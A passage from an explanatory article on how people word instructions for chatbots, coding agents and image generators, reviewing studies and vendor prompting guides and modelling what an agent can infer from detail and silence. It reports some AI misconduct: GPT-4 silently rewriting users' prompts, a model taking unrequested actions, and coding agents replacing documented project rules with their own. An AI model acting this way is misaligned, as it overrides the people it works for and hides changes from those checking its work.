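| Explicitness and clarity | −0.5% | No |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% | No |

Zhang and Yu published only relative differences, to protect customers' privacy. For example, if messages to chatbots averaged 3 for politeness, messages to humans would have averaged about 3.4.

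Of the six ratings, informativeness comes closest to measuring detail, because it covers whether a message gives actionable or detailed information that would help to resolve the problem. Customers' messages to chatbots were about as informative as their messages to humans, but less polite. Zhang and Yu illustrate the two styles with a 21-word request for help with flights and hotels for a trip to Paris, which a model condensed to "paris next month. flights hotels?" The short version omits the greeting and most of the grammar but keeps nearly all the information.

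The main limitation of these results is that Zhang and Yu compared existing conversations rather than randomly assigning customers to a human or a chatbot. Customers who reached a human may have had different problems, or may write more formally to anyone. Zhang and Yu also don't report checking the model's ratings against human ratings, and a scale from 1 to 5 could miss a single important omission. They describe the messages to chatbots as shorter but give no lengths.

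An earlier experiment avoided this last problem. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company to different versions of its online chat in February 2019. In every version, a chatbot introduced itself as automated, and employees behind the scenes answered whatever it couldn't. Some customers read in the greeting that a human colleague would see their message if the chatbot didn't know the answer. Others were told only when an employee stepped in, some were told both times, and some were never told.

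The researchers then ran a similar experiment online, in which 288 people asked about an unexpectedly high phone bill. No employees took part this time, regardless of what the chatbot said. The table shows the average number of words per message.

| When people learned of a human colleague | Customers, 2019 | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| In the greeting | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| When one "stepped in" | 7.2 | 10.6 |
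| Both times | 8.9 | 12.3 |

Among the real customers, mentioning a colleague in the greeting made messages about 23% longer. It also made them more like ordinary sentences, with a higher share of grammatical words such as pronouns and prepositions.

In the online experiment, people who knew about a human colleague were more concerned about making a good impression, and this concern statistically explained part of the change in how they wrote. How competent or warm they thought the chatbot was did not explain the change. So people can write more to a human than to a machine without thinking the machine is less able to understand them.

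The extra words didn't necessarily add detail. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of a customer who could type "wrong bill" or write a greeting, explain that a bill has just arrived and must be wrong, and ask for help. The polite version is eight times as long but describes nearly the same problem.

Longer, more natural messages could also be harder for the chatbot to handle, and a short one such as "wrong bill" may have worked better. This chatbot, which predated today's language models, tried to match each message to a known type of request, and passed the message to an employee unless it was at least 95% confident of the match. Employees sent an average of 1.03 replies per chat when the greeting mentioned them, compared with 0.74 when customers never learned about them. Gnewuch and colleagues attribute the increase largely to the longer, more natural messages.

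Customers wrote less to a machine than to a human, while Petridis and colleagues' professionals wrote twice as much. The two results are compatible if people save courtesies for humans and give machines more steps and constraints. Courtesy can make up most of the difference in length in a one-line question about a bill, but it matters much less than the steps and constraints in a brief for months of work.

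The stakes also differ, because a customer who gets a useless answer can retype the question in seconds, while a manager might lose weeks of work. None of these studies had the same people write both short questions and long briefs, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

### What requests to coding agents leave out

The comparison with a human reader doesn't show whether people tell language models enough for the task. The best recent evidence on this comes from programmers who use coding agents, which are language models that can read and change the files in a software project.

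Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, started with a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. They took the first request in each session and removed those that didn't ask for any programming work, which left 718. They then had a language model sort the contents of each request into categories. A request to fix a bug could include:

- the problem
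- the desired behavior
- steps that reproduce the problem
- the environment, such as which software versions the programmer was using
- anything else, such as a link or a date

A request for a new feature could include the feature itself, the motivation for it, and anything else.

In 88% of the real requests, programmers gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with a link or other minor information. Just 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two standard tests of coding agents, were this sparse. Only about 5% of the real requests included the desired behavior or the motivation.

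To test whether the missing information mattered, the researchers rewrote 381 tasks from those tests to resemble real requests. They removed most of the categories and made the style more casual, but kept each task the same. All seven models they tried solved fewer tasks, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. The average drop was about 9 points for bugs and 4 for new features.

More capable models weren't clearly better at handling the sparse requests. The model that solved the most original tasks fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and the one that solved the fewest fell from 34.1% to 30.1%. Each of the seven models lost between 10% and 16% of its original successes. They covered only part of the range available in 2026, so the strongest models might have lost less.

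Some omissions mattered much more than others. Stating the desired behavior raised the success rate for bug fixes by 8 percentage points, and stating the motivation raised it for new features by up to 7. Steps to reproduce a bug and information about the environment made no measurable difference. Casual wording had small effects that varied between models. This fits the customer-service results, because people lose little by being blunt with a machine if they still include the necessary information.

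Under the rule for when a detail is worth giving, a sentence that raises the success rate by 8 points is worth writing if a failure wastes more than 12.5 times as much time as the sentence takes to write. For a sentence that takes 20 seconds, that is a little over four minutes. Many failed repairs must waste more time than that, so a good number of these requests probably gave too little detail for the task.

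Comparing length alone would have understated the difference in content. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the tasks in several standard tests. The rewritten tasks averaged 1,417, even though none contained more than a problem or feature and minor additional information. Programmers often need to include code and error messages to describe a problem, so a request can be long without any description of what the program should do instead.

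The gap between 88% and 7% isn't a fair measure of how differently people instruct machines and humans. The test tasks come from reports that people wrote for the human maintainers of software projects, but test designers choose informative reports, and many projects give people a form that asks for the environment and the steps to reproduce the bug. The reports also go to strangers who can't see the writer's computer. A coding agent often works on that computer, so a programmer who leaves out the software versions may be judging correctly what the agent can find for itself.

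The agent may also receive information beyond the first request. Projects often contain files of standing instructions, which Kim and colleagues did not count when they measured length. Programmers can also add details later in the conversation, much as people do with a colleague.

### What models do without being told

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt is harmless if the model would have met it anyway. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts, including ones from Anthropic and Google. The researchers got others by asking a language model what could go wrong or what was missing from other models' answers. Human annotators then chose the requirements that seemed important.

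The researchers wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements. They tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all now well out of date, and checked whether the answers met all 20.

In 41.1% of cases, the model met a requirement more than 98% of the time without being told. The figure depended heavily on the type of requirement:

| Type of requirement | Cases where the model reliably met it unprompted |
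|---|---|
| About format, such as starting with a summary | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' own prompts | 65.2% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Conditional, such as warning about bad weather | 22.9% |

A conditional requirement, such as "leave the laptop open if a backup is running", is easy for both the instructor and the model to overlook because it matters only in certain circumstances. A model asked to clear a desk would usually not need this instruction, so someone who tested it when no backup was running would conclude that it could do the task.

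Developers also seem to say too much, since 65.2% of the time the models would have reliably done what the developers asked for even if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The same prompt could therefore give too much detail about formatting and too little about exceptions.

Stating many redundant requirements can do harm. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues also used a program to search for the best set of requirements to state. The resulting prompts were 41% to 45% shorter, and the answers met 3.8 percentage points more of the requirements, counting those the prompts no longer stated.

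A developer who expects the model to change may have good reason to state a requirement that the current model already meets without being told. When developers replaced one version of a model with another, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, if the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to give them. Developers may also have written redundant instructions for older models that needed them, so the redundancy doesn't show that they thought the current model took instructions literally.

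Yang and colleagues chose what to leave out of the prompts, so their figures show the effects of omissions but not how often people make them in practice. Kim and colleagues' data give some evidence of how often people do so in programming, but neither team asked people why they left things out.

### Does confidence in the model cause the omissions?

One possible reason is that people overestimate what a fluent model can work out for itself. *Position* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim about what it calls "Fantasia interactions," named after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and wakes to a flood because the broom never stopped. According to the paper, AI assistants seem fluent and good at reasoning, so users often assume that they can infer missing goals or resolve ambiguity, and give them poorly specified problems.

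The paper cites three works for this claim. One is about people who write essays with ChatGPT, and the other two are about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. These topics mainly concern how people treat a model's answers. Someone can trust an answer too much even after asking a complete question, so the works are indirect evidence at best that confidence in a model makes people leave things out of their instructions.

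Jo and colleagues also suggest that people may underestimate what a model can do. For example, a user might type a short, generic command because they don't realize that an assistant can take on a very specific role.

The briefs that Petridis and colleagues collected are a problem for the simplest version of the claim, that confidence in a model leads people to leave things out. Participants thought the AI was extremely powerful and had just heard that it was competent, yet they doubted its ability to fill gaps and told it twice as much as they told a colleague. If confidence does cause omissions, it has to be confidence that the model will work out what the instructor left unsaid. A user may or may not get that confidence from seeing the model write fluently.

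People also leave things out for reasons unrelated to the model. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier research on communication and linguistics that found underspecification to be common in human language. Long before chatbots were in common use, Miller's students left out necessary steps when they wrote instructions for a new clerk.

Some people haven't decided what they want. A participant in Petridis and colleagues' study said that people often don't have a clear picture of it at the start of a project. Petridis and colleagues also cite research which found that people who post jobs online for human workers often begin with only a vague idea of what they need, and revise their instructions after seeing the workers' mistakes.

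Others know what they want but can't easily put it into words, or don't recognize what is relevant. Jo and colleagues describe a user who asks for advice on being more productive without realizing that they are burned out. This user couldn't have mentioned the burnout, however poor they thought the model was. Even when the goal is clear, working out which parts of it to mention takes effort, and people tend to prefer quick action with an immediate result to careful planning.

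A quick first attempt can also be sensible. Many people pay a fixed subscription for an AI assistant, so, as Jo and colleagues point out, each additional prompt feels free. Suppose the user thinks the model has a 50% chance of getting a detail right if the prompt leaves it out, and a 95% chance if the prompt includes it. By the rule for when a detail is worth giving, the user should still leave it out unless a failed attempt would be more than about twice as much trouble as typing it. Someone who gets an answer in seconds and can spot a mistake at a glance might therefore leave out many details even with little confidence in the model.

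The evidence on beginners fits these other explanations at least as well. Jo and colleagues cite *Why Johnny can't prompt*, the 2023 study of people without AI expertise, for the idea that people explore with a model rather than deliberate first. Yang and colleagues cite it when they describe developers who start with a minimal prompt and add instructions when something goes wrong. Either habit would produce a sparse first prompt, even from someone who expected it to fail.

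The possible causes lead to different predictions about what would make people say more:

| If people leave things out because... | They should say more when... |
|---|---|
| they think the model will fill the gaps | they hear that it is bad at this |
| they haven't decided what they want | they have seen some examples |
| they struggle to put it into words | they can choose from a list |
| they don't know what the model can do | they see what others have asked it to do |
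| they can cheaply try again | each attempt is slow or expensive |

The last prediction fits the difference between the programmers' sparse requests and the long briefs for months of work. Some software engineers probably write both kinds, and they wouldn't need to change their opinion of AI to do so, because a failed bug fix is usually less serious than a failed project. But the two studies also differed in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

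Testing the first prediction requires varying what people hear about a language model's competence while keeping everything else the same. None of the studies in this section did that. Petridis and colleagues described the AI to every participant as competent. The experiment with "basic" and "advanced" start-up screens did vary apparent competence, but it used an older kind of program and measured which words people chose, not what they left out.

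In a follow-up experiment with 410 people, Gnewuch and colleagues tested whether a hint that a chatbot might fail changes how people write to it. The original message about a human colleague had implied that the chatbot might not know the answer, while the new version said neutrally that a colleague would help if the situation required it. The new wording made no significant difference to how people wrote. But the study looked at customer-service messages, and it measured features such as length and sentence structure rather than missing information.

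A better experiment would give all participants the same list of requirements for the finished work, so that nobody had to discover their own goals. Half would hear that the model was good at inferring what people leave unsaid, and half that it was bad at this. Everyone would get only one attempt. If confidence in the model causes omissions, the first group should include fewer of the listed requirements in their prompts.

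## How instructors adjust after seeing what the machine does

An instructor who has watched a machine work no longer has to rely on its label, voice or reputation. Suppose the agent closes the laptop while clearing the desk and ruins a backup. The instructor finds the ruined backup, decides that the agent won't notice such things by itself, and adds "leave the laptop open" to the next request. The result has changed the instructor's partner model and therefore the next instruction, which will produce another result to learn from.

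How well instructors can adjust depends on how clearly the result shows what went wrong. If an agent told to put papers on a shelf leaves them on the floor, it may have misunderstood "shelf," or it may have found the shelf full and made a poor choice. An instructor who sees only the papers on the floor can't tell whether to use clearer words or add an instruction for when the shelf is full.

### Longer prompts for a better image generator

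In the largest experiment on this loop, run from December 12 to 19, 2023, Jahani and colleagues recruited 2,059 people online and analyzed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 of them. Each person saw one of 15 target images, such as an architectural photograph, and had up to 25 minutes to reproduce it with an image generator. They had to submit at least 10 prompts, and the best-performing fifth earned triple the $4 fee. The generator kept no memory of earlier prompts, and participants knew this.

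The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator:

- DALL-E 2, the older model
- DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction to leave the participant's prompt unchanged (which reduced rewriting but didn't eliminate it)
- DALL-E 3 in its default setup, in which the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt first, usually adding detail

Participants did not know which version they had, or that their prompts might be rewritten. Apart from chance, the groups could therefore differ only because of the images they got back. The experiment shows what people learn from a machine's output, but it does not measure the effect of the machine's reputation.

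People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting wrote prompts that were on average 24% longer than those written for DALL-E 2, and the gap widened with each attempt. The extra length wasn't padding, since nouns and adjectives made up 48% of their words, compared with 49% for the DALL-E 2 group. They were also more likely to refine their previous prompt.

The researchers scored how close each image was to the target using a neural network that converts images into lists of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. They generated 10 images from each prompt and averaged the scores, because the same prompt can produce different images. The DALL-E 3 group's images scored 0.0164 closer to the target, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal.

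Some of this gain came from the better model and some from the better prompts. To separate them, Jahani and colleagues waited several weeks and then ran the prompts from both groups through both models:

| Prompts written by users of | Run on | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | (baseline) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |

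Changing only the model, from the first row to the second, accounts for 51% of the total gain, and changing only the prompts, from the second row to the third, accounts for the rest. This split is rough, because the reported p-value for the effect of the prompts (0.024) implies a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, or from less than a tenth to about nine-tenths of the total gain.

The last row shows that longer prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, the older model, so its users lost little by writing shorter ones.

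The group with hidden rewriting beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. It filled gaps with what would generally make a good picture, but participants wanted a particular one. The rewriting may also have disrupted the feedback loop, since participants were judging their own words by images made from GPT-4's. The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from each problem.

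These results fit poorly with the idea that people say less to a machine as it becomes more capable. But in a copying task, a better model can hardly raise *p* (gap-filling), because it can't infer that the target image contains a red lamp if the prompt doesn't mention one. It can still raise *q* (comprehension), so more details become worth giving.

The experiment doesn't imply that people will write longer prompts for current models, because in most other tasks the model can fill in more of what a prompt leaves out. Both versions of DALL-E are long out of date, and even in Jahani and colleagues' formula, the best amount of effort falls once a model is capable enough. The task has also changed. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* recommends giving the model a reference image for visual work, because an image can convey details that are hard to put into words. People who choose a model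 by name also start with expectations about it, which the experiment removed by not telling participants which model they had.

The finding that ordinary people can adjust their level of detail in under half an hour, without training, is more likely to carry over to other settings. Jahani and colleagues found no evidence that strong and weak performers benefited differently from adjusting. They also didn't test which changes to the prompts helped, so the benefit may not have come from the extra length.

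### Describing the same things again

DALL-E did not remember earlier prompts, so people had to describe everything in each new one. When a partner remembers the conversation, people have a reason to say less over time, because "the rabbit again" can replace a full description.

Human pairs adjust readily. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, from January 2026, a director typed descriptions of 12 baskets so that a partner could put them in the right order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. In 32 pairs, both players were people. In another 22, a human director worked with GPT-5.2, which had its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

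Directors used about 100 more describing words per round with the AI than with a person, or about eight more per basket. They cut back with both kinds of partner, by about 32 words per round with the AI and 37 with a person, so the gap didn't close. Pairs of people also became more accurate, rising from 80% to over 90%, while pairs with an AI matcher started lower and didn't improve.

The researchers had told participants that their partner might be a person or an AI. Directors paired with the AI evidently worked it out, since they later rated their partner at 11 on a scale from 0 ("definitely AI") to 100 ("definitely human"). In Dunn and Cai's experiments with colored shapes, the supposed computer and the supposed person followed the same script. In this study the partners behaved very differently, so the extra words may be a response to what the AI did rather than to what people believe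 about computers.

People can learn to supply redundant details when a machine keeps asking for them, as one of the published dialogues shows. In each of the first two rounds, the director described a basket as the front-facing rabbit, and the AI asked whether it was the one with little feet. In the third, the director mentioned the feet without being asked, although the basket was distinctive enough to identify without that detail.

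The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which partners took turns describing abstract shapes for 50 rounds. Pairs of people and pairs of AIs both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Mixed pairs did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the model to write more concisely and more like a human.

Seeing the work may also affect whether people shorten their instructions. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a study in which 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. A "helper" who could see the target pattern told a "worker" which four of 24 tiles to place, and where. The same tiles came up in each of four puzzles. Twenty of the participants were helpers, and half of them could see the worker's board.

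The helpers who could see the board used fewer words as they went from puzzle to puzzle. The others showed no significant reduction. They seem to have settled early on very exact language, including grid coordinates and identification numbers, perhaps because they had no way to check whether looser language would work. With only 10 people in each group, a significant change in only one is weak evidence that the groups differed.

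The identification numbers came from the AI, which needed them to move the tiles and kept mentioning them. Some helpers started using them too, typing instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0." This very short instruction specifies both the tile and the place exactly, but it saves effort only for someone who can remember or look up which tile is number 0.

### What people learn from being understood

People start copying a machine's words before they have evidence that they need to. In *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent* (2023), Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski had 90 students order office supplies with a simulated chatbot. The chatbot first named some items for the student to find in a catalogue, and then the student named the same items for the chatbot. Twenty-three of the items had two common names, such as "couch" and "sofa," and the chatbot always used the less popular one.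 Another 30 students named the items without seeing the chatbot's words.

| What the chatbot understood | Students' answers that used its word |
|---|---|
| Only its own word | 76.4% |
| Its own word, and the popular word half the time | 72.2% |
| Both words | 66.5% |
| Both words, but students never saw the chatbot's choice | 21.7% |

Seeing the chatbot's word raised people's use of it by about 45 percentage points, even when the popular word would have worked just as well. Learning that no other word worked added only about 10 more. Ostrand and colleagues conclude that people's existing assumptions about a chatbot's poor understanding affect their word choice much more than how well it actually understands them.

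The 10 points are good evidence of learning from feedback. The 45 points are harder to interpret, because people also copy each other's words and this experiment had no human partner for comparison. A student who discovered that both "sofa" and "couch" worked also had no reason to change, since "sofa" is no harder to type, whereas an instructor who is typing out unnecessary steps can save effort by leaving them out.

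Any learning happened quickly. The share of copied words didn't change significantly between the first, middle and last thirds of the experiment, each with about eight of the two-name items.

A machine's tone seems to change how people instruct it less than its words do. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, had 312 people find an embassy on a map by asking a chatbot for directions. For about half of them the chatbot was warm and encouraging, and for the rest it was brief and businesslike. The friendly version wrote longer messages, but the people using it didn't write longer messages or send significantly more of them.

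Dunn and Cai's participants picked up the habit of adding redundant words from a partner that had the same task, so they could model their descriptions on its descriptions. Derner and colleagues' participants asked a chatbot for directions, so its style was a poor guide to how much they needed to say. These participants also had only eight minutes, and someone who spends months giving instructions to a chatty assistant might still come to write more.

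### After something goes wrong

The classic research on how people respond to machine errors concerns speech. In 1998, Sharon Oviatt and colleagues studied people using a simulated system that sometimes failed to recognize what they said. When people repeated themselves, they spoke more slowly, paused more and pronounced their words more clearly. Speaking this way makes sense if the machine misheard, but it adds no information about the task.

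People have responded differently to other failures. When Fischer and Moratz's robot displayed "error," many people broke their instructions into smaller steps. Students could switch to "sofa" when their chatbot didn't understand "couch." If a generated image lacked something that was in the target, people could add it to the prompt.

One explanation is that people fix whatever the failure seems to point to. An image can show exactly what is missing, so the instructor knows what to add. When the machine reports only an "error", people fall back on their beliefs about machines, which happened to be wrong in the robot's case. To test this, the same machine would have to fail in the same way for everyone but give some people more information about the cause.

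People can't correct an error they don't notice. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzles, pairs made more mistakes when the helper couldn't see the board, yet they made fewer corrections and asked fewer clarifying questions. The AI's behavior was part of the cause. When one person placed a tile and asked "is that right?", the AI replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next tile.

Corrections don't always last, either. One helper told the AI to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the correction when the tile came up again in the next puzzle. One correction would usually be enough for a person, but it makes sense to include the rotation in every instruction to a machine that doesn't retain corrections. The added detail might look excessive to anyone who hadn't seen the earlier mistakes.

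Some people stop trying to clear up misunderstandings. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed their partner was an AI rather than a person. In the basket game, some people following an AI's descriptions at first asked it clarifying questions but then gave up. If they had been giving the instructions, their messages would have become shorter because they had lost confidence in the AI, not gained it.

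### Why beliefs lag behind machines

Instructors who give too much detail rarely find out. In the earlier example, the instructor thinks the literal listener has a 20% chance of leaving the laptop open without being told. Closing the laptop counts as a loss of 10 and adding the clause as a loss of 1, so the instructor always includes the clause. If an update raises the real chance to 95%, the clause is no longer worth including, but the laptop stays open as before, so the instructor sees no sign of the improvement.

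An instructor can discover that the machine has improved only by leaving the clause out, and a careful instructor has little reason to try. By the instructor's own estimate, leaving it out once would raise the expected loss from 0.4 to 8 and save 1, for an average net loss of 6.6. If the machine had improved, dropping the clause would save only about 0.5 per request.

People who overestimate a machine find out when it fails. Someone who thinks it has a 95% chance of doing the right thing without the clause, when the chance is really 20%, will leave the clause out and soon lose a backup. People will therefore probably underestimate a machine for longer than they overestimate it, if its failures are easy to see. If nobody checks the backup for a year, overconfidence can last just as long.

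A company may also keep using an old prompt with later models even after the person who wrote it has changed their mind about what a model can understand.

### When old instructions meet a new model

Developers of language models regularly tell their customers to rewrite old instructions. In 2025 and early 2026, much of this advice was about models that had begun to take instructions more literally. Anthropic described its Claude 4 models as following instructions more precisely than earlier ones, and warned that customers who liked the old models' "above and beyond" behavior might now have to ask for it. OpenAI warned in its *Prompt Migration Guide* that GPT-4.1 could take unclear or poorly phrased instructions literally, and told users to make each instruction explicit.

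When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while the new one took them literally. It warned that old prompts could therefore produce unexpected results and advised users to adjust them. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* gave a similar warning to users of the ordinary chat application.

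Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests that the user didn't make. Someone who wants the same formatting throughout a document should say that the formatting applies to every section.

Anthropic uses code-review programs to illustrate the problem. A prompt written for an older model might say "be conservative" or "don't nitpick." Opus 4.8 is better at finding bugs, but it may follow that instruction more faithfully and leave out minor bugs it has found, so the program reports fewer than it did with the older model. Anthropic suggests asking the model to report every issue and rate its severity, then filtering the list. For users who want only the important bugs, it suggests defining the threshold concretely.

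Instructors also exaggerated to get older models to use tools more often. Some wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." in their prompts. Anthropic warns that this wording may make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overuse the tool, and recommends "Use this tool when..." instead. In both examples, the instructor had worded the instructions for a machine that only partly followed them, so a machine that followed them more closely did more than the instructor wanted.

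The advice for Opus 4.8 was soon followed by partly contrary advice for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, and a notice reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog gives June 9 as Fable 5's first release date. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic says that a brief instruction can steer most behavior as well as a full list can. The company warns that reusable instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for this one and can make its work worse. It recommends removing instructions that no longer help, but still advises users to give their reasons.

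Users should also state what Fable 5 must not do, because it occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. So the advice for instructing a more capable model is to give fewer steps but keep the reasons and the constraints.

OpenAI's advice has moved in a similar direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that the company told developers to start again with the smallest prompt that works. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI recommends reconsidering old instructions to "be concise," because the model's writing already tends to be. It also advises users to say which decisions need their input and to let the model make reasonable assumptions about the rest. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI offered an add-on that lets its coding agent apply the recommended changes to a project, so instructions can now change before the person using them has revised their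 beliefs about the model.

These guides are better evidence of how models changed than of how people did. The companies test their models extensively, but they publish few measurements with their advice and don't report how many customers follow it. Developers who leave an old prompt alone will often get acceptable results, so they have no reason to suspect that a shorter prompt would work better.

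## What an agent should infer from detail and from silence

An agent told to "clear my desk" has to estimate both what the instructor wants and how much the instructor thought they needed to say. An instructor who doesn't mention the papers on the desk may not care about them, or may care a great deal and assume that any sensible agent would realize this.

### What silence means

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the instructor wants the papers at hand when the visitor arrives. An instructor who wants this mentions the papers with probability 0.9 if they think the agent takes instructions literally, and 0.2 if they think it can fill gaps. An instructor who doesn't want this never mentions them.

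Suppose 200 instructors think the agent takes instructions literally. Of the 100 who care, 90 mention the papers and 10 don't. The 100 who don't care also say nothing, so only 10 of the 110 silent instructors care, or 9%. Among 200 instructors who think the agent is capable, 80 of the 180 silent ones care, or 44%. If the agent has no idea which group its instructor belongs to, it should pool the two groups, which gives 90 out of 290, or 31%.

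The rest of the instruction helps the agent tell whether the instructor thinks it is literal or capable. Suppose an instructor who thinks the agent is literal has a 0.8 chance of spelling out an obvious step, such as putting the dirty mug in the sink, and one who thinks it is capable has a 0.1 chance.

| Instructors who don't mention the papers | Number | Number who care | Chance of caring |
|---|---|---|---|
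| Think the agent is literal | 110 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Think the agent is capable | 180 | 80 | 0.44 |
| Both groups | 290 | 90 | 0.31 |
| Both groups, obvious step spelled out | 106 | 16 | 0.15 |
| Both groups, no obvious step | 184 | 74 | 0.40 |

A sentence about a mug therefore halves the chance that the instructor cares about the papers, because someone who bothers to mention the sink would probably have mentioned the papers too.

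Real instructions may be much less revealing than those in the example, where an instructor who thinks the agent is literal is eight times as likely to include an obvious step. If the ratio were only 1.3, as it was for the redundant words in Dunn and Cai's first experiment, seeing an obvious step would lower 0.31 only to 0.29.

Silence can also have causes that the example leaves out. An instructor who doubts that the agent will understand may keep the request short and so not mention the papers. If such people mention the papers only 10% of the time when they care, the chance that a silent one cares is 0.47, almost the same as before the request. Other instructors don't know there is anything to mention. According to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, a listener can take "some" to mean "not all" only if the speaker was in a position to know whether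 "all" was true. Someone who hasn't seen the desk today can't tell the agent about papers that a colleague left there an hour ago.

Human listeners make allowances of this kind. Wu and Cai describe an experiment in which a speaker looked in a refrigerator and said that it contained bananas and apples, without mentioning the pears. Participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was non-native as when the speaker was native. These listeners were judging the speaker's competence, but an agent must also judge how competent the speaker thinks it is.

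Silence matters least when nearly everybody wants the same thing. Suppose that 99% of people would mind losing a backup. Even if those who mind think the agent is literal and would mention the backup 90% of the time, there is still a 91% chance that a silent instructor minds, so the agent shouldn't treat silence as permission to close the laptop.

### A requirement or a helping hand

Detail is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the instructor writes "put the blue mug in the sink," and the agent finds an empty dishwasher next to the sink. The instructor may have chosen the sink deliberately, perhaps because the mug isn't dishwasher-safe. Or they may have named it only to help a machine they thought wouldn't know where dirty mugs go.

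When one person states the obvious to another, the listener may look for a reason. In an example from *Hey, guess what* (2026), a speaker says that someone thanked their boss and meant it. A listener who trusts the speaker to be informative may conclude that this person doesn't usually mean it. Psychologists call this an atypicality inference. Not everyone draws it, and *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) cites evidence that people with higher reasoning ability draw it more often.

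Whether an agent should treat "in the sink" as a firm requirement depends on how capable the instructor thinks the agent is. A stated detail is stronger evidence of a requirement when it comes from someone who rarely spells out obvious steps. Suppose that 20% of instructors need the mug to go in the sink, and that 90% of those say so. Instructors who don't need it there still mention the sink as often as any other obvious step, with probability 0.8 if they think the agent is literal and 0.1 if they think it is capable. The chance that "in the sink" is a firm requirement is then 0.22 if the instructor thinks the agent is literal and 0.69 if the instructor thinks it is capable. If the agent can't tell which kind of instructor it has and considers both equally likely, the chance is 0.33.

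There is a good case for following the step anyway. The instructor may know something the agent can't see, and following the step usually has little downside. An instructor who dislikes the outcome can also tell that the step was bad and change it. An agent that rewrites its instructions without saying so prevents this, and may make the instructions worse, as GPT-4 did with people's image prompts.

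The case for departing from instructions is that people can be wrong about how to get what they want. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. But according to the shop's records, a payment that timed out has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly as it is told will charge customers twice. Steps can also stop being useful, as when a company keeps a prompt it wrote for a weaker model.

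The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Departing from a firm requirement loses whatever the requirement protected, while following needless help loses the benefit of the better method. With a 0.33 chance that the sink is a requirement, departing is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than half as large as the possible loss. The threshold is 0.28 times the loss if the instructor thinks the agent is literal, and 2.25 times if they think it is capable. A dishwasher saves someone a minute of washing up, which is worth less than 0.28 times the value of a good mug, so the agent should use the sink in every case. In the shop, departing risks little, because the owner wants working payments and doesn't care about the retry module itself.

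Agents sometimes defer too little to what they are told and sometimes too much. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at tasks like this one. In 25, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended its own version. In 10, it had acted on the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

This reasoning applies much more to steps than to constraints. An instructor may say "throw nothing away" because they think the agent is too literal to know better, but they still want it to throw nothing away. Checks are similar. Some of the professionals who told an AI to stop and report did so partly to keep up with its work, so an agent that skipped the reports because it was sure of its own judgment would defeat that purpose.

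### Which wrong assumption costs more

An agent may have to settle on one assumption about its instructor, and can then ask which assumption does less damage if it is wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this question for robots that learn what people want by watching them. They distinguish two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- A literal person simply does the task well.
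- A literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal person.
- A pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach a literal robot what they want.
- A pedagogic robot assumes that it is watching a pedagogic person.

("Literal" has a different meaning here from "literal listener." Milli and Dragan's literal robot does draw conclusions, but it doesn't assume that anyone is trying to teach it.)

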